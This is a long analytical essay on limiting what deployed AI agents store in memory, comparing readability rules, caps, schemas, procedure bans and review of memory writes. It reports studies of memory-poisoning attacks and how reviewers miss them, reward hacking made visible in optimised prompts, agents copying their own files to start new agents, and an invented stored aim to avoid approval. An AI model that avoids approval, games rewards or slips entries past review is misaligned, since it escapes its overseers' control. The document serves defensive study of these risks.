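The most far-reaching form of unreadable memory is a change to the model's weights during use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, it is no longer the model its developers tested. In the notation of *NextMem* (2026), which proposes a vector memory for agents, the weights become $\theta^0 + \Delta\theta^t$, the original weights plus everything the updates have added by time $t$. A readability requirement excludes such changes at any size, even the 26-byte update described earlier.

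An agent can also store vectors without changing its weights. *NextMem* describes an encoder that turns a text of $n$ tokens into $L$ vectors of $d$ numbers each, with $L$ much smaller than $n$. Software then places these vectors among the model's input embeddings, which normally represent tokens, so the model can use the content without turning it back into words. A vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers takes up 65,536 bits, compared with about 17 for a token, though a model can probably use only a fraction of the vector's capacity.

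A learned soft prompt also consists of vectors at the model's input, but they needn't encode any text. They work like an instruction, but nobody writes them; training adjusts them until the model does better at some task.

The fourth form is cached activations. As a model reads, it computes intermediate results for each token at each layer and uses them to process later tokens. Software can save these results in a KV cache and load them in another session, where the model continues as if it had just read the text. A method called Cartridges instead trains a small component that has a similar effect and takes up less space.

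Developers use these forms mainly to save computation. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) explains that they spare the model from rereading its history as tokens. However, latent memory (stored vectors and activations) is hard to inspect, edit or trace to the evidence behind it, according to *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026). Changing the weights also requires more training for each new fact, which Du gives as one reason why most deployed agents keep their memory in stores that people can inspect. Most current products would therefore need few changes to comply with a readability requirement.

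The boundaries between the forms of memory are blurry. *Toward Efficient Agents* classifies MemoryLLM, a system that updates a pool of memory vectors inside the model's layers, as parametric memory (memory in the weights), while *Beyond Memory Construction* classifies it as latent memory. A rule that admits only human-readable entries avoids the disputes over classification that a list of forbidden technologies would run into.

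### Readable text behind a vector index

Many agents store entries as text but find them by comparing vectors. The software computes a vector for each entry and another for the current task, then retrieves the entries whose vectors are closest to the task's. People can't read the stored vectors, so the requirement, taken literally, would rule them out.

It makes more sense to allow the index as long as the model receives an entry's text rather than its vector, and the developer can rebuild the whole index from the text with a fixed encoder. Such an index contains nothing the agent has learned beyond the entries themselves.

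The second condition excludes indexes that learn. Some systems train the retrieval step on which past experiences turned out to help. Suppose the assistant's index learned never to return the entry about Friday's failed timeout. A person reading the store would find the entry and assume that the assistant still used it, even though the assistant would never retrieve it.

A KV cache can pass a similar test if the agent keeps the text and the cache is exactly what the model would compute on reading it, because the cache then only saves time. A Cartridge fails because even someone who knows which documents it came from can't read what the training kept. An adapter also fails, even if the developer keeps a full log of the training data, because an agent that reads a log can behave quite differently from one trained on it.

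### The case for readable memory

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of posts by Subramani, Arike, Herd and four others, makes the fullest argument for keeping memory readable. It calls the updates an agent makes after release unbounded if they can move the agent arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested, and legible if people can read them. Both properties are matters of degree, and unbounded updates can still be legible, since researchers may learn to interpret some weight changes.

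If an agent's weights are frozen and its memory is a text store, developers can restore the tested agent by emptying the store, or remove one bad entry and keep the rest. If the weights have been changing, developers can restore an old copy, but they lose everything the agent has learned since. Even with text, deleting an entry doesn't undo what the agent has already done because of it, or remove other entries the agent derived from it.

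The sequence's main concern is changes in what an agent wants. Its third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. An agent that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases where these aims conflict, and it might resolve the conflict by ranking one above the other two. If it saves the ranking as a sentence, a monitoring model could notice it and developers could delete it before the agent does anything dangerous, but a ranking stored in the weights leaves no sentence for them to find.

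This is only a hope, and according to the post it depends on models doing most of their step-by-step reasoning, as well as their remembering, in natural language. A second benefit seems more certain. Developers sometimes remove dangerous material from training data, but an agent that learns after release can come across it again. If the agent's memory is text, a filter can check what it kept as well as what it saw.

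To judge how interpretable a memory is, Subramani and colleagues use four axes:

- Storage: whether memories are in natural language or in vectors.
- Retrieval: whether people can tell how the agent finds a memory.
- Modularity: whether people can detach the memories from the model.
- Usage: whether the agent reasons about a retrieved memory in words, or can act on it without mentioning it.

Storage and modularity cover much the same ground as DeChant's first and third principles. Applied to the forms above, the axes give roughly this picture:

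| Form of memory | Storage | Retrieval | Modularity | Usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text file loaded in every session | Readable | Nothing to search | Detachable | May go unmentioned |
| Text behind a vector index | Readable | Partly clear | Detachable | May go unmentioned |
| Stored vectors, caches, soft prompts | Unreadable | Varies | Usually detachable | Direct |
| Adapter | Unreadable | No separate step | Detachable | Direct |
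| Changes throughout the weights | Unreadable | No separate step | Not detachable | Direct |

A readability requirement applies only to how an agent stores its memories. The agent can still act on an entry without mentioning it, so a developer who wants to know which entries influenced the agent would also have to log what it retrieved and read its reasoning.

The sequence also contains an argument against text, which is that a text-based agent can easily copy the files that hold everything it has learned. In a scenario the third post takes from another writer, an agent copies the files that define its personality and starts new agents that read them, without having to steal any weights. Text also works across models, whereas an adapter or a stored vector usually works only with the model it was made for. Subramani and colleagues still worry more about goals spreading unseen through opaque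 memory that many agents share. That seems right where someone reads the files, but requiring memory to be readable doesn't stop an agent from copying it.

### Reading an entry and foreseeing its effect

The best evidence that written lessons can reveal bad behaviour comes from *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, which compares two ways for a model to learn from a faulty reward. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, while GEPA uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite another model's instructions to raise that model's reward. Biddulph and Carroll tried both in three settings where bad behaviour earned the highest reward. In one, users asked about mistaken or speculative ideas, and the reward favoured agreeing with users whose history showed that they trusted advice uncritically.

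GEPA's instructions for that setting explicitly told the model to check the user's history, confirm the suspicions of trusting users and debunk those of sceptical ones. Across the three settings, most of the prompts that caused frequent cheating also described the cheating. Models that learned to cheat at similar rates through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning.

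The same experiments also show the limits of reading an agent's memory. Biddulph and Carroll had a model delete the passages that described cheating, which reduced the cheating and generally kept the legitimate gains. In a few cases, though, harmless-looking phrases that remained still caused some cheating. In an early version of another setting, the model left out criticism of its own work even before optimisation, so GEPA didn't need to write the trick down. Someone reading the memory sees what the agent has added to its original behaviour but can miss a fault that was there from the start.

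An entry can also be clear, true and harmful, like the assistant's discovery that the build report counts skipped tests as passed. A manager could approve that entry as accurate without thinking about what the assistant might do next. Text can also contain more than its reader notices. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which compares reward hacking through weights, prompts and the selection of outputs, recommends testing behaviour after any inspection of a prompt, and the same advice applies to an agent's memory.

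Even honest notes may become harder to read. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a post by HunterJay, proposes training a model to write better notes by rewarding it when a fresh copy does well using them, with a small penalty for length. HunterJay acknowledges that this could make the notes so dense that people struggle to read them. A readability requirement would need to specify a reader, such as an engineer on the team who has not worked with the agent.

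The amount of text is also a problem for reviewers. HunterJay estimates, deliberately on the high side, that an agent doing ten tasks a day would write 10,000 tokens of new memories daily. Reading them would take about half an hour, not counting the longer documentation the agent would also write. The estimate doesn't cover how well reviewers judge what they read.

### What readable memory costs on the same tasks

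The most direct comparison is in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an agent running Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, a series of related tasks in each of four environments: 22 faults in xarray, a Python library; 21 jobs with files in simulated apps; 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory; and 44 faulty queries to one financial database. The agent made 16 attempts at each task, which the researchers scored before it could learn from that task. It learned only from its own attempts and from feedback such as how many tests had passed. The researchers repeated each series in five different orders.

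In the text condition, the model's weights stayed frozen and the software put transcripts of earlier attempts into the context window. These are episodes, so a readability requirement would allow them. In the weight condition, the agent had no transcripts. After each round of attempts, a method called GRPO adjusted an adapter to make the choices in the better attempts more likely. Another condition combined the two. The table shows success rates. Its transcript rows use the rule that did best on average, which kept one successful attempt per task until the space ran out.

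| What carries over | Python library | File jobs | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Weight changes (GRPO) | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Transcripts | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Both | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

A readability requirement would move this agent from the last row to the one above it, a loss of 2.2 points. The standard errors of those two averages are 1.0 and 1.3 points, so the true loss could be close to zero. The loss also depends on which transcripts the agent keeps. When the software also admitted failed attempts and stopped adding transcripts once the space was full, weight updates added 6.3 points and helped in all 20 series. Self-distillation, another way of changing the weights, scored 27.1% on its own, slightly worse than learning nothing.

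Mirtaheri and colleagues also looked at what the weight changes added. With transcripts, the agent stopped looking up things it had already seen, such as an app's documentation, but it also skipped checks that the new task needed. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a repair without running any queries first. Adding GRPO brought much of the checking back. In one task, the agent had to split an electricity bill among roommates. With transcripts alone, it succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts and read back its payment requests before finishing in only one of them. With transcripts and GRPO, it succeeded in all 16 and read the requests back in seven.

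So what the agent didn't learn from text here was largely a habit of checking. A stored reminder to check might supply some of that habit, but the experiment didn't include one. It also used one small model and short series of tasks. On the database tasks, where the series was twice as long, weight changes did about as well as transcripts, which hints that a readability requirement could limit an agent's learning more as it gains experience.

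Other comparisons point both ways:

- *GEPA* (2025), which introduced the prompt-rewriting method, reports that it beat GRPO on five of six tasks with up to 35 times fewer attempts. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, it scored 38.6% after 678 attempts, against 35.9% for GRPO after 24,000.
- Biddulph and Carroll found that in two of their three settings, no optimised prompt matched the reward that reinforcement learning reached. Showing GEPA examples from the trained model closed part of the gap. But their rewards favoured cheating, so some of the missing reward was probably no loss to the user.
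- Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, present a service that updates the weights of deployed agents. According to Mirtaheri and colleagues, weight updates did better there than text in the context window, on an adversarial test of following instructions.
- *Route to Remember* (2026) trained users' memories into a model's weights. This worked very well for recent material, but the model forgot facts as they aged and couldn't tell when it had never recorded a fact. Text was better in both cases, though it costs tokens on every turn.

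*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on text. It compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, another small model, which learned to use tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA improved finance scores by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared during the biology stage. Only a form of self-distillation finished at or above its starting level on all three tasks.

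Updating facts produced a different result. The researchers tested each method on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia and on facts that had stayed the same. GEPA learned the changed facts best, with F1 scores up to 0.24, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation had been the most stable method across subjects, but here its score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15.

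GEPA forgot because it kept a single prompt and rewrote it at each stage, much as the agents in the study by Zhang and colleagues made their lessons worse by editing them. An agent with separate entries for finance and biology could retrieve whichever it needed, so these results reflect the effects of continual rewriting more than the limits of text.

The study also tested an agent in a copy of Gmail, where each step depended on the one before. A text playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training on a stronger agent's successful runs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success from zero to 40%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the models differ and only the smaller one learned from a stronger agent. Cartridges and a related compression method hardly helped the model learn new tasks, so banning that kind of memory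 would mostly reduce efficiency.

For an agent that repeats related work in one place, a reasonable estimate is that requiring human-readable memory lowers scores by zero to six points. The agent also has to reread text. The estimate is based on results from one small model, and nobody has published a similar test on a frontier model over months of use.

### Does open-ended learning need new weights?

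Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks requiring human-readable memory could be far more limiting for open-ended continual learning. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes his definition of this as inventing new fields, then more fields that build on them, with no outside help, as humanity has done since 30,000 BC. He believes language models can't do this at all, but if they can, he expects it to require constant changes to the weights.

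Byrnes supports his argument with a thought experiment in the discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He imagines a model trained on text that contains no linear algebra and nothing that depends on it. The model is then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asked hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes predicts that it will fail.

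His reason is that a model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrix multiplication, and before that matrices. If the weights contain none of these ideas, the model has to work through all of them again in every pass. Notes don't help, because the model reads them with the same unchanged weights, and they make no more sense to it than the textbook did. A student with the same books would succeed after some weeks because her brain changes as she studies.

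One reader replied that writing removes the limit on depth. A conclusion from the top layer becomes a token that is fed back in at the bottom layer, so each pass can start from the results of the last. If the model wrote a good enough explanation of a matrix, its cached activations for that passage would work much like updated weights. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations, and that no text could explain eigenvectors within one pass to a model that had not been trained on any linear algebra. The reader agreed that current models are bad at this but thought reinforcement learning might teach them to write explanations suited to themselves, though neither side had run the experiment.

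The same reader also argued that automating AI research might not require learning this deep, because statistics and machine learning already supply most of the concepts. HunterJay makes a similar case for ordinary jobs. A model with a long context window, short notes and detailed documentation can learn what one company needs. Every few months, a new model with greater general ability replaces it and is given the same notes. This arrangement would remain legal under a readability requirement, because the developer changes the weights before release and can test the result.

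If Byrnes is right that an agent needs new weights to build new fields of knowledge, requiring human-readable memory would interfere little with everyday work but would prevent the agent from building such fields by itself, which is the learning a cautious regulator would most want to stop. If his critics are right, the requirement would reduce an agent's usefulness less than he thinks, but it would also do less to prevent that learning.

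In the introduction to *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, Subramani and colleagues partly agree with Byrnes. They see a strong case that some learning needs weight updates, and they warn that competitors might overtake agents limited to text. In their third post, they suggest that companies could keep agents with unbounded updates mostly in-house, for problems such as cancer research, and release tested snapshots to everyone else. A readability requirement that covered only released products would not apply to the in-house agents.

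## What can review of memory writes catch?

A readability requirement lets an agent store any entry that a person could read, even if nobody ever reads it. Write review adds a check between the agent's decision to save an entry and the moment the entry joins the store. Let $\phi(c)$ be 1 if the agent, given context $c$, decides to save entry $m$, and let $\rho(m)$ be 1 if the reviewer approves it. The store then changes only if

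$$\phi(c)\cdot\rho(m)=1$$

Most current agents have no review step $\rho$. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) studied how outsiders plant false entries in agents' memories and found that typically nothing checks an entry once the agent has decided to save it. About half of their attempts to plant an entry succeeded on two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent.

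The simplest form of memory write review checks only the new entry, without the context it came from or the rest of the memory store. Most of the weaknesses of write review come from these two missing inputs.

### What triggers a write

Dash and colleagues describe four channels through which agents write to memory. The first two columns below summarise the channels, and the third lists the information a reviewer would lack if they saw only the memory entry.

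| Trigger | What determines the content | What the reviewer lacks |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit command to remember something | The command | Who gave the command |
| A standing instruction to save useful information | The model's judgement of what is useful | Where the information came from |
| Compression of the session when it ends or the context window fills up | The compression prompt and the model's summary | What the summary left out, and the source of each statement |
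| A completed task that looks reusable | The model's judgement that it has found a procedure | The run behind the procedure, and whether it succeeded |

Explicit commands are the easiest to review. If a user tells the debugging assistant to remember that the payments service uses PostgreSQL, a reviewer can check that the entry matches the command. But most of what an agent learns from its own work comes through the other three channels. When the assistant compresses a 50,000-token session into a paragraph, a reviewer who reads only the paragraph can't tell whether it leaves out a condition that a lesson depends on.

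New skills need more than one review because the agent may revise them. Dash and colleagues found that Hermes Agent writes new skills without inspection and can revise them after using them. It treats steps that ran without error as validated and builds on them, so a reviewer who approved only the first version could miss most of the final procedure.

Where the check runs also affects what it can catch. If a developer attaches it only to the agent's "save" command, summaries and skills may reach the store unchecked. A check at the store would cover all four channels, but not past sessions or a code repository that the agent can search.

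### Review by fixed rules

Fixed rules are the fastest form of review and the cheapest to run. One example is Agent Memory Guard, an open-source tool from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, the tool screens everything the agent reads from or writes to memory for planted instructions, leaked secrets or personal data, changes to protected entries and unusual sizes. A policy file then determines whether the tool allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks the entry.

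The project tested the guard on 40 harmful entries and 15 benign ones. The guard caught 37 of the harmful entries, missing two credentials and one very large record, and raised no false alarms. The median delay was 59 microseconds.

These are small samples. The detection rate of 92.5% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 98%. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 18%, because a guard with that rate would have a one-in-twenty chance of letting all 15 benign entries through ($0.82^{15}\approx0.05$). At that rate, the guard would stop up to 36 harmless writes a day for an agent that makes 200.

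The guard is not designed to limit learning. It would presumably allow the assistant's three-step repair, because the repair contains no secrets, changes no protected entry and is short. A developer could add rules about which fields and values are allowed, but that would amount to automatic schema validation.

### Review by a model

A language model can judge what an entry means, which fixed rules can't do. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested a system called AM-Sentry that reviews entries at one of three levels of strictness:

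1. A model answers yes or no to whether the entry is likely to be useful later.
2. A model scores the entry's origin, trustworthiness, type and usefulness, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a decision.
3. A model scores seven items, including whether the entry could change the agent's behaviour, contains directives or contradicts other memories. A bad score on the first of these is enough for rejection. A second model then checks for signs that the entry manipulated the first.

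The researchers built an office assistant that handled email and calendar invitations, then tried to plant misleading information in its memory across 16 scenarios, five memory designs and four models. Without review, the agents stored about 98% of the planted entries. The table shows how many each level of review blocked when the entries were in their hardest-to-detect version.

| Level | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
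|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 3% | About 20% | Almost none | Many, along with legitimate entries |
| 2 | At most 29% | About the same as level 1, sometimes less | 16–30% | Fewer than level 1 |
| 3 | 85%, averaged over GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini | Included in the average | Included in the average | 23% |

Level 3 was far better than the others, but only with a capable model. Llama, the smallest of the four, couldn't handle the longer checklist. Torres and colleagues also tried a second check when the agent retrieved an entry. The reviewer then has the current task as well as the entry, which provides some of the context missing when the entry was written. With both checks at their strictest, planted entries changed the agent's behaviour in fewer than 12% of attempts with the three stronger models and 20% with Llama, compared with about 60% with no defence. But the attackers in these tests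 didn't adapt to the defence, and the researchers chose the weights in their formulas by intuition.

Torres and colleagues measured how well the agent later answered questions and carried out tasks, using a simulated work week of 32 emails and invitations. They don't report how many benign writes each level refused. With one memory design, A-Mem, level 3 or the retrieval check lowered the overlap with reference answers by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Losses were small except, again, with Llama, which refused many legitimate entries even at level 1. But the questions and tasks mostly relied on facts such as meeting times and contact details, not on lessons from the agent's own attempts.

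One of the five designs, ExpeL, did store successful plans, and its performance tended to fall as the levels became stricter. The checklist may explain this, because it penalises directives and anything that could change the agent's behaviour, and a useful procedure contains directives that change behaviour.

The level 2 formula has a similar effect. It calculates a risk score of

$$V=t\,(1-o)$$

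where $t$ is 0 for a fact, 0.7 for a workflow and 1 for an instruction, and $o$ ranges from 0 for an unknown origin to 1 for a statement by the user. AM-Sentry rejects entries with a score of 0.6 or more. A workflow dictated by the user scores 0. The published scale has no value for a workflow that the agent worked out for itself. If the model classed its origin as unknown, the workflow would score 0.7 and AM-Sentry would reject it, so a decision about one label could turn this defence against attacks into something close to a ban on self-written procedures.

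### Can a reviewer spot an entry that raises capability?

The tests of Agent Memory Guard and AM-Sentry measured how well a reviewer detects planted entries. To limit learning, a reviewer would have to notice honest, accurate entries that make the agent much more capable. Neither test included such entries, so their detection rates don't measure that ability. Skill at detection may not transfer even between closely related tasks. When Torres and colleagues ran their planted entries through a model trained to detect prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in an agent's input), the model caught none of them.

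Entries that raise an agent's capability are probably harder to spot. An instruction to work step by step looks trivial, but it can greatly improve one model and do nothing for another. The reviewer also may not know whether a saved procedure came from a successful run, a distinction that mattered a great deal in the study by Jiang and colleagues.

The reviewer could test an entry instead, by giving the agent the same tasks with and without it. A gain as large as GPT-4o's on Game of 24 would show up within about ten puzzles. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60%, the reviewer would need nearly 400 runs with the entry and as many without it. Even if the reviewer reused one set of runs without new entries all day, testing 200 entries separately would take almost 80,000 runs.

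The reviewer would also have to choose the right tasks. Someone testing a coding assistant only on software repairs wouldn't find out that it had become much better at arithmetic puzzles.

### Harmless entries that add up

A reviewer could judge every entry correctly and still miss what several entries do together. For example, a reviewer enforcing a ban on procedures would be right to approve each of the four facts behind the assistant's release checklist, even though together they supply the procedure. *MemPoison* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar weakness in security checks, which admit records that seem benign but become harmful when the agent retrieves them together.

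A reviewer could compare each new entry with the old ones, but the number of combinations grows quickly. A day's 200 entries contain 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three.

Researchers at the universities of Regina and Calgary used 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks to examine how attacks on memory develop over time. According to *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), a Russian news report, the study appeared in *IEEE Access*. It covered chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift.

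In an article from The Conversation, republished by the South African technology site Stuff, one of the researchers explains that slow drift and backdoor attacks could escape checks on individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. An agent's behaviour could also look worse, then better, before the attack fully developed, so a reviewer watching for a steady rise in risk might stop too early. The researchers recommend testing the whole sequence of interactions. The article doesn't give the share of attacks that step-by-step checks missed, and because the attacks were simulated, the results can't show how common such attacks are in practice.

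Memory entries can also combine to cause harm without any attacker. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, gave AI office assistants up to about 4,000 ordinary interactions and saved a copy of their memory after every 200. They asked the assistants the same 40 questions with each copy and with no memory, and counted the unsafe answers that occurred only with memory, such as revealing one patient's details to another.

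As the memory grew, the rate of such answers rose to between 30% and 50% in designs that searched widely through old entries, but mostly stayed between 10% and 20% in a design that favoured recent ones. The researchers chose questions likely to cause trouble, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use. The rise mostly persisted when they shuffled the interactions, which suggests it comes mainly from the amount of stored material.

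In one case, the agent had two legitimate emails about severance pay, £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another. It summarised these as a range for European staff, and later promised a third employee £20,000. A reviewer could easily have approved the facts in both emails, and might have found the summary reasonable too.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work in a user's files and command line. Each agent had a note on how to do a job, such as a health check on a service, and the note could lead it to expose passwords. When the researchers left the note unchanged but added up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated memories, the agents exposed passwords more often in all seven combinations of model and platform. The effect of an approved entry can therefore change with what the agent stores later, which the reviewer can't know when approving it.

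Checking entries at retrieval helps with this problem because the reviewer has the new question and everything the agent is about to read. The researchers' monitor for the office assistants caught 97–98% of the violations. But its F1 scores imply that only about 40–54% of its warnings were correct, so it would interrupt a lot of harmless work.

A reviewer may also eventually approve a lesson it usually rejects, because an agent that faces the same problem every week may keep proposing it. If the reviewer rejected the lesson 85% of the time, and each decision were independent, the lesson would have an 80% chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts ($1-0.85^{10}$). The true chance should be lower, because a reviewer would probably judge similar entries similarly, and software could compare new entries with earlier rejections.

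### Review by a person

A person who knows the project can sometimes supply the missing context. An engineer might remember that the cache had frozen on 3 March and reject a release procedure that always restarts it. But human review is slow. If an agent makes 200 writes a day and each takes 30 seconds to review, that is 100 minutes of work, so one reviewer working eight hours without breaks could cover fewer than five such agents.

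Under that workload, reviewers may start approving entries by default. A reviewer who reads half the entries and spots 90% of the bad ones among them catches only 45% of all bad entries. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most entries may be harmless. A developer could measure attention more directly by mixing in test entries that the reviewer should reject.

A model could save time by sending a person only suspicious entries, such as those that contradict existing memories. If it flagged one entry in ten, the daily workload would fall to ten minutes. But the person would never see the entries the model missed, and a model that looks for attacks is unlikely to flag an accurate lesson that makes the agent more capable.

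Random sampling avoids that bias with the same reviewing effort. A reviewer who checked 20 of the 200 entries would soon notice if the assistant kept storing code despite a ban. But any particular entry would have only a 10% chance of being in the sample, and unwanted entries would have to make up about a tenth of the day's writes before the sample had a 90% chance of including at least one. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to enforce a rule against something common, but it would probably miss a single short entry that changes how the agent works.

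In batch review, a person reads the day's entries together, grouped by topic, along with related older ones. This makes combinations easier to spot, and the reviewer can judge ten nearly identical entries at once. The developer must decide whether the agent can use new entries before they are reviewed. Holding them back is safer, but the agent might then repeat Monday morning's mistake on Monday afternoon.

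A developer could also test the whole batch. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ask the same questions with successive copies of the memory, and their method would work just as well with tests of skill. Comparing the memory before and after a day's writes would take about 800 runs to detect a rise from 50% to 60%. If the test showed an unwanted gain, the developer could reject the whole batch or look for the cause by testing half the entries at a time. Halving would find a single responsible entry in about eight rounds, but if the gain came from several entries together, splitting the batch could make the gain disappear.

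## How do the five restrictions treat the same ten memories?

Suppose the debugging assistant has finished fifty maintenance tasks and wants to keep ten entries. This example is invented.

1. A fact about the database: "The payments service uses PostgreSQL."
2. A colleague's preference: "Dana likes releases to be quick."
3. A 30,000-token log of a successful release, including every command the assistant ran.
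4. A one-line insight about the order of steps: "Update the database before running the tests."
5. A seven-step release checklist in plain prose.
6. A 40-line script that carries out the release.
7. A 300-byte program that tries every combination of library versions until the build passes. It can repair any build that fails because of mismatched versions.
8. A table of 5,000 customer codes, each a random six-digit number.
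9. A standing aim: "Prefer routes that need no approval."
10. A 26-byte weight change from a training run on the assistant's past attempts, which makes the model more likely to work through a problem before it answers.

The size cap is 2,000 tokens. The schema has records for services (name and database), customers (number and code) and releases (date, whether anyone approved it, hours taken and outcome). No field accepts free text. The human reviewer is an engineer on the team who sees one entry at a time and approves it if it is clear and accurate and seems safe.

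| Entry | Tokens | Cap | Schema | Narrow ban (code) | Broad ban (prose too) | Readability | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database fact | 10 | Kept | Kept* | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Colleague's preference | 10 | Kept | Blocked | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Release log | 30,000 | Blocked* | Blocked | Depends* | Depends* | Kept* | Depends |
| Insight about order | 10 | Kept | Blocked | Kept | Depends | Kept | Kept |
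| Checklist | 100 | Kept | Blocked | Kept | Blocked* | Kept | Kept |
| Release script | 500 | Kept | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Kept | Kept |
| Search program | 100 | Kept* | Blocked | Blocked* | Blocked* | Kept | Kept |
| Customer codes | 15,000 | Blocked | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Depends |
| Standing aim | 10 | Kept | Blocked | Kept | Kept | Kept | Depends |
| Weight change | None | Kept* | Blocked | Kept | Depends | Blocked* | Blocked |

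Each verdict is based partly on reasoning from the rule's wording and the entry's size, which determine whether the rule admits the entry. An asterisk marks the 11 of 60 verdicts for which an experiment has also measured how keeping or losing that kind of entry affects an agent's performance.

### The cap keeps the method and drops the data

The cap blocks only the two largest entries. The seven short text entries take about 740 tokens together, which leaves more than 1,200 tokens free.

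Someone who wanted to limit the assistant's abilities would probably rather block the search program than the customer codes, because the codes mostly spare it some lookups, whereas a stored search program added 80 points to GPT-4o's score on Game of 24. But the program is short, because it contains only a method and the computer finds the answer for each build. The codes follow no pattern, so even the most compact encoding would need about 99,700 bits. Since 2,000 tokens can hold at most 33,200 bits, the assistant would have to drop two-thirds of the table.

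Blocking the log also leaves room for whatever the assistant learned from it. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) puts the compression at 10 to 100 times when experience is turned into procedures, and about 1,000 times when it is turned into general rules. At those ratios, the log would shrink to a procedure of 300 to 3,000 tokens, or a rule of about 30.

A token cap allows the weight change because it counts only text. A cap of 8 KB, which is similar in size, would have room for about 300 such changes.

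A cap is best at stopping an agent from accumulating details it can't infer, but it doesn't stop the agent from keeping short lessons that apply widely. It does the most harm to work that depends on old evidence or changing facts. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested agents on questions about facts that had changed during long conversations. Agents were less accurate when they used a bounded memory they maintained themselves instead of the full context.

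The short lessons left behind also may not make up for losing the log. In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues hid an agent's episodes and left it only the lessons it had written. Its accuracy fell back to what it had been without memory, perhaps partly because it had written so few lessons. A cap doesn't prevent bad lessons from building up either. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, performance peaked after about 20 steps and then declined at every memory size the researchers tried.

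### The schema admits 5,000 codes and refuses one preference

The schema blocks eight of the ten entries, more than any other restriction. It blocks a six-word preference but allows the whole customer table because the designer defined a record for customers and none for colleagues, though another designer could easily have done the opposite.

These verdicts also depend on having no free text. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) shows a memory record that the coding assistant might create while checking a colleague's changes. The record has separate fields for a subject, a fact and citations to the code, but the fact field holds free text: "API version must match between client SDK, server routes, and documentation." This is a rule for future work, and the debugging assistant's insight about updating the database first would fit in the same field.

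The schema has no field for the standing aim, but the assistant could form it again from the release records. Suppose releases with approval took two days, releases without it took three hours, and nearly all of them succeeded. An assistant trying to finish releases quickly would have a reason to avoid approval.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) analyses a similar case involving medical advice. In the agent's records, cautious emergency recommendations earned low ratings when they turned out to be false alarms, while reassurance earned high ones. The agent's goal drifted from keeping people safe to maximising its ratings. The records were probably also biased, because patients who suffered serious harm often couldn't leave feedback. The release records would have the same gap if nobody traced later faults back to the releases that caused them.

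A strict schema is therefore best at stopping unforeseen lessons and written procedures, but it doesn't stop an agent from drawing inferences from outcomes. It limits the agent most in open-ended work, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar fault. Petrov and colleagues accept that searching ordinary text remains useful for exploring a subject or recalling the general theme of a discussion. Under the schema, the assistant could answer "Which database does the payments service use?" but not "What did we think was wrong with the cache?"

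### The bans depend on what counts as a procedure

The narrow ban removes the release script and the search program but leaves the checklist, which a capable model can use to write the script again. The broad ban removes all three.

The log is harder to classify because it is an episode that includes commands. If the ban covers only entries meant to explain how to do something, the log stays. If it covers any stored command, the developer must delete the commands or describe them in prose. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, agents' success rate on the stream of puzzles was 20 percentage points lower with prose than with code.

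Under the broad ban, whether the insight is allowed depends on its wording. "Update the database before running the tests" is banned as a two-step instruction, while "The tests need the updated database" is allowed as a fact, even though the agent learns the same thing from both.

Sorting entries by file type wouldn't solve this problem. *Memory-Skill Isomorphism* (2026) proposes storing memories in the same file format as skills, so that an agent finds and reads both the same way. The agent would still write them differently, appending new memories to a record but rewriting skills and checking them again. A developer could use that difference to stop an agent from refining a skill. But the agent could still append a finished checklist as a memory, so somebody would have to judge its content.

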